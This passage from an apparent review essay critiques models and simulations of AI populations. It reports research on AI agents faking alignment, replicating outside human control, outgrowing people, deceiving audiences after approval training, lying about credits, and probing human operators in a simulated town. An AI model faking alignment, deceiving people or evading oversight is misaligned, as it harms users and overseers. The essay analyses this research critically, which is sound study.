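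Their main finding is that people and AI together did not outperform the better of the two alone in any of 2,640 combinations of settings. This follows from the model's assumption that the quality of AI-assisted work equals the AI's own quality, so human skill can't improve it. Di Santi and Florida recognised this and added a term that gives credit for human skill in assisted work. The combination then did better than either alone in 556 of 1,215 runs. Experiments with people are needed to determine which version real teams resemble.

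Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, add a feedback through training data. People who leave more of their thinking to AI produce poorer text, developers train the next models on that text, and the models get worse. The equation for human cognition is

dH/dt = a(1 − u) − buH + r,

where u is the degree of reliance on AI, a and b are the rates of growth and decay, and r stands for outside support such as education. H settles at [a(1 − u) + r]/(bu), which falls whenever u rises. The conclusion that reliance weakens human thinking is therefore already in the equation.

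The loop is also incomplete because the equation for H does not include the quality of the models and u is fixed. People therefore never rely less on models that get worse, though doing so could slow or stop the decline.

Wu and colleagues also report a critical level of reliance at which the healthy state becomes unstable, but this doesn't follow from their published equations. For any fixed u, all three equations are linear and have only one equilibrium, which is stable for every u above zero. They placed the threshold where data quality falls fastest as u rises, but a smooth decline can have a steepest point without the equilibrium losing stability. They present the model as conceptual, and it is mainly useful for the predictions it suggests, such as that text by heavy AI users should become less varied.

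### When lost skill becomes lost influence

None of these models has a variable for influence. People who can't run a power grid can still decide how it is run, provided that some engineers understand it and answer to them. A population's average skill is therefore a poor guide to its influence. An average of 0.3 could mean that every doctor has 30 percent of full skill, or that three in ten are fully skilled and the rest have no skill. In the second case, the experts could still check the AI's work and train successors. People can also lose influence without losing skill, as when an employer replaces a translator who is as good as ever.

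*The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) describes two ways individual delegation can harm a group. First, people may approve AI advice without checking it, which Boudreaux hopes to detect by tracking how often they override it. Second, when many people consult the same system, their decisions become more alike, which can leave the group worse off even if each person decides better.

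A calculation illustrates the second problem. Suppose 100 officials review a harmful proposal, and each has only a 5 percent chance of spotting the flaw. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them objects is 99.4 percent. If they all rely on a single AI system that spots such flaws 90 percent of the time, each official is far more likely to spot the flaw, but the chance that anyone objects falls to 90 percent.

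Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno add that different AI systems, personalised advice or distrust could keep decisions diverse, and that nobody yet knows how common this kind of delegation is. Most studies survey people about whether they use AI or would be willing to, and few observe what people do when a decision matters.

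## Models of selection among AI systems

AI systems change over time, partly because people make more copies of some than of others, but models of delegation usually treat AI as a fixed tool and describe how people change. Suppose two families of customer-service assistants start out equally common, and companies expand their use of one by 50 percent a year and of the other by 40 percent. After 20 years, the first family makes up 80 percent of the total, and its habits have become the usual ones. This can happen even if neither family has a goal and nobody wanted those habits to spread.

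Selection of this kind requires only that systems differ, that copies inherit the differences, and that the differences affect how many copies people make of each. In the donor game, the program selected strategies by letting richer agents hand theirs down. In the economy, customers, investors and engineers select whenever they buy, fund or repair one system instead of another.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, draft dated November 2026) uses a mathematical model and some simulations to examine whether this process would favour AI systems that benefit people. Lo and Zhao disclose that ChatGPT and Claude supplied derivations of several results, so the proofs need independent checking, although a reader can verify the central formula by hand.

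### Lineages and shared failures

A lineage is a family of AI instances that share weights (the numbers set during training) and infrastructure. In Lo and Zhao's model, an instance is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a standard model. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes three months to a year.

In each cycle, an instance either spends all its earnings on further copies (the self-directed action) or spends part of them on a service to people, such as public health work (the aligned action). "Aligned" therefore describes an instance's behavior, not its motives. Each lineage has an aligned share, the probability that any one of its instances takes the aligned action, which carries over to the next cycle.

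Lo and Zhao find that selection can preserve alignment when AI lineages are exposed to shared failures. Without such failures, selection would seem to eliminate helping people, because a lineage that helps makes fewer copies of itself. If its help makes people richer or more numerous, all lineages benefit, including those that contributed nothing. But a faulty update, a power shortage or a shutdown can stop every instance of a lineage at once, and people do much of the work of restoring them. Helping therefore reduces copying in every normal cycle, but it improves a lineage's chance of being restored after a shock if people prefer to restore the instances that served them.

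### Why selection maximises the average logarithm

An example with invented numbers shows how the insurance works. Self-directed instances double in a normal cycle, but a shock eliminates nine in ten of them. Aligned instances multiply by 1.5 in every cycle, because people restore them. Each cycle has a 0.2 probability of a shock, so a typical run of five cycles includes one.

| Aligned share | Growth in a normal cycle | Growth in a shock | Average of the two, weighted by probability | Growth over five cycles with one shock |
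|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 2.00 | × 0.10 | 1.62 | × 1.6 |
| 0.74 | × 1.63 | × 1.14 | 1.53 | × 8.0 |
| 1 | × 1.50 | × 1.50 | 1.50 | × 7.6 |

The purely self-directed lineage has the highest average growth factor but by far the lowest actual growth. Populations grow by multiplication, so one factor of 0.1 cancels more than three doublings. The ordinary average is misleading because it heavily weights rare histories without shocks, in which the self-directed lineage becomes enormous.

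Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The logarithm of a lineage's size after many cycles is its starting value plus the sum of the logarithms of its growth factors. Over a long time, the average of these logarithms settles at its expected value. A lineage with a higher expected value will eventually outnumber one with a lower value by any factor. For an aligned share f, the expected value in the example is

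0.8 × ln(2 − 0.5f) + 0.2 × ln(0.1 + 1.4f),

which is highest when f is about 0.74. The mixed lineage beats the fully aligned one because its self-directed instances grow faster in normal cycles, while its aligned instances carry it through the shocks.

If people became less careful about which instances they restore, the number of self-directed instances might be multiplied by 0.8 after a shock instead of 0.1. Over the same five cycles, a purely self-directed lineage would then grow 12.8-fold, while a fully aligned one would still grow 7.6-fold. The aligned share that selection favours would fall to zero. It would reach zero even at a factor of 0.75, where aligned instances still do twice as well as self-directed ones in a shock.

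### Two thresholds

When people restore instances after shocks but give no rewards in normal cycles, the favoured aligned share in Lo and Zhao's model is

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a)/(2s − 1),

or 0 or 1 if the result lies outside that range. Here p is the probability of a shock and c is the cost of alignment as a share of an instance's earnings. The targeting accuracy s is the probability that people restore an aligned instance, and they restore a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. The formula applies when s is above one half, since people who choose at random give no advantage to alignment. Autonomy, a, is the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a share of what people can do for it.

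The term p/c is the value of alignment as insurance. The rest is the protection that self-directed instances get without paying for it, through people's mistakes or through self-repair. Lo and Zhao use a shock probability of 2 percent and a cost of 10 percent as an illustration, and their formula then gives these values:

| Targeting accuracy | Favoured aligned share without self-repair | Autonomy at which the share reaches zero |
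|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 95% | 15% | 13% |
| 90% | 8% | 6% |
| 85% | 0% | |

Selection eliminates alignment when people's targeting is less than about 86 percent accurate, even in a lineage that can't repair itself. It also does so when autonomy exceeds about 20 percent, however accurate the targeting is. Below that level, more accurate targeting can make up for some autonomy.

These figures assume that the instances of a lineage choose independently, since a lineage can spread its risk only if some instances help people and others don't. Copies of one model often behave alike, as in the two-server experiment, so Lo and Zhao also analyse a lineage whose instances all take the same action in each cycle. Selection then leads to full alignment or none, apart from exact ties. With the same shock probability and cost and perfect targeting, an autonomy of 0.6 percent is enough to eliminate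 alignment, compared with 20 percent when instances choose independently. This version may be more realistic for populations of identical agents.

Rewards in normal cycles are a much stronger incentive than the promise of rescue. If people give a bonus to the instances they judge to be aligned, and s is the accuracy of their judgments, full alignment becomes the best strategy once the bonus times (2s − 1) matches the earnings an instance loses by being aligned. If accuracy is 90 percent and alignment reduces earnings by 10 percent, a bonus of 12.5 percent of normal earnings would be enough, even if shocks were very rare.

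Autonomy can also rise over time, for example if a lineage invests in its own repair systems. Lo and Zhao show that when this investment buys more protection than spending the same money on alignment, the favoured lineages cross a critical threshold and abruptly drop alignment completely. Dependence on people can also weaken without any new technology. If people can restore only a fixed number of instances, each doubling of the AI population halves the human help available per instance and doubles the relative importance of self-repair.

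### Who pays for the targeting

Finding out which instances deserve restoring takes time and money. Lo and Zhao divide people into those who target their help and those who help indiscriminately. Everyone may benefit from aligned AI, but only the targeters spend time and money on checking. If the benefits reach everyone equally, targeters have fewer descendants than other people and eventually disappear, and alignment disappears with them. Aligned AI in this case resembles what economists call a public good, which people can enjoy without contributing to it.

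If targeters get some benefit that others don't, the outcome depends on how many targeters there are. A few targeters affect AI behaviour too little for their gains to outweigh what they lose by targeting. Above a critical share, they cause enough alignment to make targeting worthwhile, and it spreads to the whole population.

The free-rider problem is real, but biological inheritance is an odd way to model it. If, for illustration, targeting reduced a person's expected number of descendants by 5 percent, the share of targeters would take 44 generations, or more than a thousand years, to fall from 50 to 10 percent. People copy one another's habits and change laws far faster than that. They can also pay for a public good through taxes, as they do for food inspection. The argument is more convincing if the targeters are companies, which could stop checking their AI suppliers within a year if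 competitors saved money by not checking theirs.

### Enough alignment for people to survive

Even when some alignment survives, the share that maximises AI growth may be too small for people. To show this, Lo and Zhao need an equation for the human population. They assume that it grows in each generation at the rate

g + E × [f × b − (1 − f) × h],

where g is the growth rate without AI, f is the aligned share, b is the benefit of aligned activity and h is the harm of self-directed activity. Exposure E increases with the amount of AI per person, up to some maximum. At maximum exposure, people keep growing in number only if the aligned share is above

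(h − g/E)/(b + h).

If the favoured share is lower than people need, and AI can outgrow people without their help, the human population falls towards zero. In the illustration above, perfect targeting produces an aligned share of 20 percent. If people needed 30 percent, they would die out even though selection would preserve some helpful behaviour.

This equation is a reduced form, meaning that it gives the effect of AI on human numbers without describing the mechanism. Its conclusions are very sensitive to numbers that nobody has measured. If b and h both equal 1 and g/E equals 0.5, the required share is 25 percent. If the human population would not grow without AI, so that g/E is 0, the share is 50 percent. If the population would shrink, with g/E at −0.5, the share is 75 percent, though Lo and Zhao exclude this case by assuming that g is positive. If the harm h were 0.5 and the other values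 stayed as in the first example, the required share would be zero, and a completely self-directed AI population could not drive people to extinction.

The equation also treats benefit to people as population growth. Better public health may well increase the population, but birth rates have fallen in most countries as they became richer, so a valuable service could leave the population smaller. People could also lose influence while their numbers grew, which is closer to what the gradual disempowerment argument predicts. The results on human extinction therefore mostly restate the assumption that self-directed AI does constant harm in proportion to exposure. The formula for the favoured share and its two thresholds don't depend on this equation, and neither does the general point that selection among AI systems has no tendency to stop at the level of alignment people need.

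### What the simulations add

Lo and Zhao's proofs mostly describe where the populations end up after unlimited time. Their simulations show how long this can take and how much it depends on luck.

In one set of simulations, AI lineages can repair themselves and people's capacity to help grows with the human population. The proof establishes that people will keep increasing if the favoured share ever passes the required level, but not how often this happens. Two runs with the same settings and starting point ended in opposite ways. In one, five shocks during the first human generation held back the AI population, which gave the human population time to grow. Human help became more valuable, and the favoured share passed the required 32 percent in the fourth generation. The other run had only one early shock, AI expanded faster, and the human population declined towards zero. The favoured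 share passed the required level within ten human generations in 52 percent of 1,000 replicates. That percentage applies only to the chosen settings, but the simulations show that the model's long-run outcome can depend on a few chance events at the start.

Another simulation covers lineages that can't repair themselves. The proof shows that the human population can't shrink to zero here, because AI would collapse with it, but leaves open whether the two would recover, settle down or fluctuate. In Lo and Zhao's run, people declined, AI collapsed for lack of help, people recovered, and then AI began to grow again.

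Selection was the slowest process in the simulations. Lo and Zhao created AI populations under strict human control, then removed the control and let selection run for 50 cycles, which they count as one human generation. The average aligned share was still at least 87 percent by then, but it was heading for 48, 38 or 20 percent in the long run, depending on the settings. The median time to get close to these values ranged from 600 to 2,200 cycles, or 300 to 1,100 years at two cycles a year. Observers in the first decades could easily conclude that alignment was stable. But developers would also redesign their models hundreds of times over such a period, and these redesigns could easily outweigh the effect of selection, making the models either more or less aligned.

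Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 random combinations of parameters and checked how often the favoured share exceeded the required one. With no self-repair and no rewards, it did so in 2.4 percent of combinations. A reward worth 20 percent of normal earnings raised this to 36 percent. An autonomy of 10 percent, without rewards, eliminated alignment in 95 percent of combinations. When they widened or shifted four of the parameter ranges in a favourable direction, the favoured share almost always exceeded the required one. They warn that the ranges are illustrative and the percentages are not probabilities of survival. The comparison still suggests that steady rewards matter more than rescue after failures.

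### A simulated society without people

Lo and Zhao at least include a human population that their AI lineages can help or harm. In *Do AI agents trump human agency?*, Monasterio Astobiza (2025) tries to answer a similar question using an agent-based model without people. He wanted to explore what the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls the obsolescence regime, in which AI systems gradually displace human judgement.

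His agents follow written rules and belong to four types. Cooperators hold the group together, defectors pursue their own gain, super-reciprocators strengthen cooperation, and free riders exploit others' efforts. He varied the resource supply, population density, stress level and network of contacts, and tracked twelve quantities. The abstract gives the size of the study as 157,097 iterations, but his blog post *When artificial agents begin to outperform us* describes 157,000 agents, which would be a very different simulation.

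Cooperation lasted only when resources were above a certain level. Sparse populations reached strong consensus, and crowded ones split into competing groups. The main outcome measure, which Monasterio Astobiza calls alignment, is how closely the agents' behaviour converges on common goals. It stayed between 0.28 and 0.37 under all conditions.

In the blog post, Monasterio Astobiza concludes that the space for human agency shrinks as artificial agents become better at alignment and optimisation. The simulation can't support this because none of its four types represents a person, so no decision can pass from people to machines and no run could have shown whether human agency shrinks. His alignment score measures agreement among agents, which need not have anything to do with human values or services to people. The score also hardly changed, although the theory would require it to rise.

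The same four types could represent villagers who share a pasture, and the results would then be about scarcity and cooperation. The interpretation added afterwards makes them results about AI. Monasterio Astobiza is more cautious in the abstract, stressing that the patterns arise from rule-following, without real understanding. To address the question in the paper's title, a model would need people who make some of the decisions, AI agents that could take over those decisions, and a measure of who decides.

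### Selection for approval

People can only reward the behaviour they see. Lo and Zhao include this problem in a version of their model where people limit the replication of instances they judge to be self-directed. Alignment reduces an instance's growth by 10 percent, and people misjudge one instance in ten. An instance can also give up 15 percent of its growth to appear aligned without helping anyone, or 20 percent to replicate outside human control.

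In this example, real alignment wins only if the punishment removes between about 12 and 56 percent of an instance's copies. Instances lose less from a milder punishment than from behaving well. Under a harsher one, aligned instances lose so much through mistaken punishments that fakers do better. Stricter enforcement can therefore make the problem worse unless people also get better at judging. If people stop punishing, the apparent alignment can vanish without any instance changing its behaviour, because the fakers were self-directed all along.

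People must also remain able to enforce the rules without AI. Lo and Zhao model this ability as insurance against AI failures, which is less worthwhile when failures are rarer. If a failure strikes in one human generation out of ten, and being independent of AI leaves a person with 30 percent fewer descendants, selection favours a population in which one third of people are independent. More reliable AI would lower that share. Occasional breakdowns preserve human ability in this model by favouring independent people, rather than by giving everyone practice as in Park and colleagues' model of delegation.

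An experiment with real language models shows how selection for approval can affect honesty. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. The model wrote two versions of each item, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, chose the one they preferred. The model then trained on the winning version. In a variant called text feedback, it also learned to predict what the audience members thought of both versions.

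The models had instructions to stay truthful, and nobody rewarded them for lying, but their training data included statements that appealed to the audience, whether true or false. After training, one model advertised a watch case as "soft and flexible silicone", although the product description did not mention the material.

El and Zou then let the trained models compete with their untrained versions on new items, and had GPT-4o check the messages for false claims. These are the results for text feedback:

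| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained version | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

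False claims became more common in five of the six rows. In the sixth, Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, so winning an audience does not always require deception. El and Zou also found that populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of harmful behaviour in the posts increased for both models.

The paper's headline figures make the trade-off look clearer than it was. The abstract pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these numbers come from two training runs of Llama. The run that gained 6.3 percentage points had a 5.7 percent rise in misrepresentation, and the run with the 14.0 percent rise gained 5.9 points. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation and populism. The social media figures, a gain of 7.5 points and a 189 percent rise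 in disinformation, do come from the same run.

The increases in misleading sales pitches are also very small in absolute terms. If each of the 1,024 test products had one pitch, the number of misleading pitches rose from about 23 to 27 for Llama and from 9 to 13 for Qwen, and differences this small could easily be chance. El and Zou repeated the check three times and got consistent results, but this tests the checker's reliability and doesn't add new pitches. The increase for Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 to 49 on the same assumption, is much stronger evidence.

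It is also unclear how much of the change was due to the audience's choices. In sales, Qwen made more false claims but won hardly any more contests, which suggests that training on its own writing may have had an effect by itself. Training another copy on randomly chosen versions would separate the two effects.

The gain in persuasion appears to carry over to people. When participants compared product descriptions written by Llama before and after training, they preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 percent, almost the same share as in the simulated audience. Both audiences judged the descriptions without using the products. Real customers can return a watch case that isn't silicone and leave a bad review, which would give honest sellers an advantage that this experiment left out. Adding returns and reviews to the simulation would show whether that advantage is large enough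 to reverse the effect.

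## How much a result depends on the model, the prompt and the run

Many of the experiments described so far had only five runs per condition, and some had only one. Before relying on such a result, a reader needs to know whether it would hold in another run, with a reworded prompt or with a different language model. Emergence World, a simulated town that attracted press coverage in May 2026, is a useful example because its results were dramatic but little evidence for them has been published.

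### Five worlds

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), a report by the start-up Emergence AI, describes five copies of a simulated town the company built, each with ten agents. Every copy had the same ten roles, such as scientist, conflict mediator and resource strategist. The agents also had the same tools, more than 120 of them, which let them move around, talk, vote and publish, but also punch, steal and set fire to buildings. The rules prohibited violence, theft and arson. Agents lost energy over time and died when it ran out. They bought more with credits, which they earned by presenting their achievements to the others for a vote.

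Four of the worlds each ran on a single language model, and the fifth mixed all four models. The runs were meant to last 15 days.

| World | Agents alive at the end | Recorded crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about 4 days | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 |

The totals are hard to compare because the worlds lasted for different amounts of time. Gemini's and Grok's agents both committed about 46 crimes a day. GPT-5-mini's low total doesn't mean its agents were orderly, since they failed to do what they needed to stay alive. The count for the mixed world is also uncertain, because a per-agent breakdown in Akkil's paper adds up to 237 crimes instead of 352.

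Emergence AI says it ran each configuration "several times" but doesn't give the number. It took all its figures from one run per world that it considered representative. Akkil and colleagues write that the numbers varied between runs while the general behaviour of each world stayed the same. Outsiders can't check how similar the other runs were, because the team released logs only for the representative ones. Akkil and colleagues make no statistical claims about how the models rank, although Fortune (2026) presented the simulations as a way to see what kind of world each model builds.

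### What a clean run can support

Suppose that a world has a probability p of collapsing in any one run. The chance that n independent runs all avoid collapse is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is only 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After one run without a collapse, the upper 95 percent confidence bound on the collapse rate is 95 percent, because a world that collapses in 19 of 20 runs would still survive one in 20. The bound falls to 45 percent after five such runs, 26 percent after ten and about 5 percent after 60. It applies only to the conditions of those runs, including the model version, the prompts and, in Emergence World, the feed of real news.

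Large differences between models take far fewer runs to establish. Suppose the Claude world survived all four of its runs and the Grok world collapsed in all four. If the model made no difference, the four collapses would be equally likely to fall on any four of the eight runs. They would all fall on the same model in 2 of the 70 possible arrangements, or 3 percent of the time. With three runs each, this would happen 10 percent of the time.

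If "several" means at least four runs, and the outcomes were as consistent as Akkil and colleagues say, the contrast between Claude and Grok is probably real under these prompts. But four runs would be weak evidence that the Claude world is safe, because they would be compatible with a probability of collapse as high as 53 percent.

### Ten agents are not ten observations

It is tempting to count the ten survivors in the Claude world as ten successes. But the agents shared a town, traded credits and responded to one another, so whatever kept one alive probably helped the others. A standard formula gives the number of independent observations that n related ones are worth:

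n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the correlation between two agents in the same run. If ρ is 0.5, ten agents are worth 1.8 independent observations. If they always live or die together, they are worth one.

Counts of individual acts have the same problem. In the Grok world, one agent punched another and the victim hit back immediately, so the second punch was not separate evidence about Grok. The Claude agents committed no recorded crimes, but they lied about money more often than the agents in any other world. Akkil and colleagues compared messages with the credit records and confirmed 18 cases in which a Claude agent claimed to have no credits while it still had some, but they counted a lie sent to five agents as five cases. The 29 messages flagged in that world, including 11 from experiments the agents had openly declared, came from about six episodes.

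Emergence AI also claims that safe agents can "learn" unsafe norms from others, because Claude agents turned to intimidation and theft in the mixed world. That world had only two Claude agents, and one committed no crimes. The other, Kade, threatened a Gemini agent and stole from it twice after that agent burned down Kade's home. Kade may have adopted its neighbours' norms, but it may also have been retaliating for the arson, and no such attack happened in the Claude world. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could place Claude agents in many towns where other agents commit crimes but never target the Claude agents.

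The comparison for Grok is also weak, because Grok filled only three of the ten roles in the mixed world. Its agents committed crimes in 4.6 percent of their actions in their own world and 0.4 percent in the mixed world. Akkil and colleagues attribute the difference to the influence of a more peaceful majority, but it could also come from the roles. Researchers could separate the two effects by rotating the models through the roles over many runs.

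Emergence AI also concludes that agent societies have tipping points, at which coordination either succeeds fully or collapses. The different outcomes in its five worlds can't show this, because the researchers changed only the model and did not test any parameter across a range of values.

### When only the wording changes

The crime counts also depend on the prompt. The prompt says both that agents can gain influence by asserting dominance through physical acts, including punches, and that violence is a crime. The conflict mediator's description recommends "physical confrontations". A model whose agents rarely punch may be more law-abiding, or it may just give more weight to one of two conflicting instructions. Testing several versions of the prompt would help distinguish these explanations.

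Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, measured how much the way a prompt is written can affect a result. They had two agents play the prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds. In each round, both agents earn 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 point if they both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 points and the other earns none. Each agent's prompt described it as strategic and eager to maximise its payoff. They wrote this description as a paragraph, a bullet list and a table, and ran each version 30 times.

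GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often with a bullet list in the prompt than with a paragraph. In another test, against a program that always cooperated, agents given a table earned 2 points more per round than agents given a paragraph, which is the whole difference between always defecting and always cooperating. Changing the format also moved cooperation between two agents by about 77 percentage points in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash, but by only about 1 in DeepSeek-V3.2, so a researcher who tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that format didn't matter.

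Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network where 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation posted and replied for 15 rounds. They measured the share of interactions that were between agents on the same side. The table gives their results for GPT-5.2.

| Simulation | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Format of the agent's description | Cooperation moved by up to 76 points |
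| Prisoner's dilemma | Game described in moral terms | More cooperation |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Format of the record of past rounds | Mostly less than 10 points |
| Social network | More initial links between like-minded agents | Same-side interactions rose from 46 to 54 percent |
| Social network | Which side held the best-connected positions | Between 69 and 76 percent |
| Social network | Ten posts in each agent's feed instead of five | Rose from 54 to 57 percent |
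| Social network | Agents' activity or length of memory | No significant change |

The researchers made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some of the smaller effects may be due to chance, but chance can't plausibly explain a shift of 76 points.

Some of these sensitivities are informative about the subject being studied. One would expect like-minded people to interact more if they start out with more links to each other, so that result shows where a claim about echo chambers applies. By contrast, nobody studying cooperation would expect it to depend on whether a prompt uses bullet points. Ye and colleagues base their proposed robustness audit on this distinction. The audit extends the sensitivity analysis used for rule-based models to the text that agents receive.

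In such an audit, researchers first state their claim and list the changes they will test. Some changes alter the design, such as the model, the memory or the network. Others alter only how the design is presented, such as the format, the order of instructions or the agents' names. The researchers also decide in advance which changes should matter and how much of the result must remain. After the tests, they classify the claim as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation or inconclusive.

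Running the same prompt more often is no substitute for this. If researchers test k wordings with n runs each, the standard error of the average result is

√[W²/k + R²/(kn)],

where W is the spread between wordings and R is the spread between runs with the same wording. Suppose W is 20 percentage points and R is 10. Thirty runs with one wording leave an error of about 20 points, while three runs with each of ten wordings leave an error of less than 7, for the same number of runs. Averaging over language models is less useful, because a company that deploys one model needs the result for that model.

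### Six principles for simulated societies

*The PIMMUR Principles* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes six principles for studies that use AI agents to draw conclusions about human groups, and checks how many published studies met them.

| Principle | Requirement | Example of a violation | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents have different backgrounds, roles or personalities | All agents are identical copies of one model | 85% |
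| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents do | The prompt mentions ten invented peers who chose A | 93% |
| Memory | Agents carry experience from one round to the next | Each agent acts only once | 84% |
| Minimal-Control | Instructions don't prescribe the behaviour under study | The prompt demands confirmation bias | 47% |
| Unawareness | Agents can't tell what the experiment is about | The prompt presents a famous game in its textbook form | 38% |
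| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data on people | They compare them only with a theoretical model | 36% |

The principles don't apply to studies of AI populations themselves. For example, identical copies would be a flaw in a simulated village, but they are realistic if a company deploys nine copies of the same agent.

Zhou and colleagues searched four databases and found 350 suitable papers from December 2022 to May 2026, which reported 576 studies. About 91 percent of the studies violated at least one of the six principles, and only 14 clearly met them all. Many papers left out prompts or other details. The percentages in the table exclude studies with missing information, so Zhou and colleagues regard them as upper limits.

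The audit depends partly on language models too. Six models judged whether studies met the Minimal-Control and Unawareness principles, and a study failed a principle if at least three of them found a violation. Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 73 percent of the studies on Minimal-Control, while GPT-5.6 Terra passed 28 percent. In a sample of 33 simulations, the models' agreement with human judges averaged 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The audit's figure for Minimal-Control is therefore rough. The conclusion that most studies have some weakness is safer, because nearly two thirds of those with enough information failed on Realism, which the six models did not judge.

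The researchers then reran five published experiments with the violations removed. In one, 30 agents discussed fake news under an instruction to prefer information that matched their existing beliefs. Without that instruction, the share of agents who ended up believing the news fell from 56 to 33 percent. In another, 15 agents passed a message down a line, and its meaning drifted faster without the instruction to be as accurate as possible. These tests are convincing because the researchers changed only one instruction in each.

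In an experiment on herd behaviour, the prompt stated how many others had chosen each answer. In a rerun, agents learned the others' views through conversation instead, and they gave up their own answers less often. This may mean that the original experiment overstated herd behaviour, or just that the majority is less obvious in a conversation than in a count.

The one finding that held was that a few agents in a growing social network collected far more friends than the rest, even when newcomers met the others in conversation instead of seeing how many friends each one had. The fifth experiment, on friends and enemies, is mainly relevant to whether agents recognise what is being tested.

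### Agents that recognise the experiment

The training data of language models includes accounts of famous experiments. An agent that recognises such an experiment may reproduce the published result from memory or act as the researcher seems to expect. The simulation then adds little new evidence. Human participants can cause the same problem. Zhou and colleagues cite a 1991 study in which economics students were more likely than others to make the choices that economic theory predicts.

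To detect the problem, Zhou and colleagues gave six recent models the instructions from each study and asked them to name the experiment and its expected outcome. The models were right in 65 percent of cases. They recognised about 95 percent of bargaining games and 91 percent of games about public goods or shared resources, the group that includes simulated fisheries, but only 25 percent of open-ended agent societies. Older models averaged 51 percent in an earlier review of 39 papers. The researchers conclude that more capable models make the problem worse, which is likely, although the two figures come from different sets of papers.

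A model that can identify an experiment when asked may not use that knowledge during the simulation. The reasoning that agents write before they act can provide stronger evidence that they recognised the experiment. In the experiment on friends and enemies, agents cited the psychologist Fritz Heider's theory of social balance, which holds that people tend to side with their friends against common enemies. But an agent may recognise an experiment without mentioning it.

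Researchers can also disguise the experiment and see whether behaviour changes. The original friends-and-enemies study gave each of three agents a list of who liked whom and asked whether its own opinions would be positive or negative. In the new version, agents had to work out the relationships from conversation and described their opinions freely. The share of balanced groups fell from 61 to 34 percent.

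Zhou and colleagues attribute much of this fall to the agents no longer recognising the theory. But the agents also had less information, and a program now had to sort their descriptions into positive and negative. Either change could have reduced the number of balanced groups. A cleaner test would change only the story and keep the same information and choices. Curvo's version of the fishery, which is about housemates and trash instead, comes close, and several models behaved very differently in it.

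Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to screen their new prompts and discarded any that revealed the theory, but a newer model might still recognize the theory in the prompts they kept. They acknowledge that they have no method for removing knowledge of the theory from a model. They suggest using models trained only on historical texts, such as Talkie-13B, whose training data can't include experiments invented later. This would avoid the problem for those experiments, but such a model could be a poor substitute for people today.

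Deployed AI agents know game theory, so it is not a defect if agents in a simulation of AI populations know it too. The danger is that agents notice they are in a test and behave differently because of it. Emergence World's prompt openly introduces each agent as an AI in "an agent civilization" and names the language model it runs on. Emergence AI reports that one agent began testing whether its public posts could influence the human operators. An agent that handles customer complaints would not get an introduction like this, and may act differently without it.

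### What exploratory runs are good for

Akkil and colleagues describe their study as an illustration of what the platform can reveal. This is a reasonable defence, because a few long, open-ended runs can turn up behaviour that nobody would have thought to test. Kade's retaliation suggests a specific question about how agents respond to attacks, and the false claims of poverty show that agents can deceive often even when no crimes are recorded.

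Ye and colleagues accept exploratory studies and ask for less evidence from them than from studies that explain an outcome or recommend a policy. But even an exploratory study should show that its result doesn't come from a single prompt, random seed or model. A small laboratory that can't afford a full audit can test the few choices most likely to undermine its claim and list the ones it didn't test.

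Emergence AI's report concludes that formally verified safety systems, whose limits on agents can be proved mathematically, must become a foundation of autonomous AI. That may be good advice, but it goes beyond the report's exploratory findings, since the company did not compare worlds with and without such systems.

Readers of an exploratory study need to know how many runs there were, how each one ended, and how the researchers chose any run they describe in detail. They also need to know the exact prompts and model versions, what changes the researchers tested, and which findings varied. Emergence AI did well to release its prompts and the logs of the published runs. A short table of the survivors and crimes in each of the remaining runs would have shown how much its main results varied between runs.

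A hypothesis from exploratory runs needs to be tested in new runs, with the prediction and the measure fixed beforehand. Akkil and colleagues report that their worlds had clearly diverged within the first week. If new runs confirm this, researchers could stop most runs after seven days and use the compute saved for more repetitions.

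## Comparing simulations with human data

A result can hold across new runs, prompts and language models and still be wrong about people, so researchers also have to compare the simulation with human data. Data they have already used for calibration can't count as validation, but they can easily break this rule without noticing. A researcher who tries nine language models and keeps the one whose behaviour is closest to real people's has calibrated the simulation, even without changing any parameters, and the chosen model will look good partly by luck.

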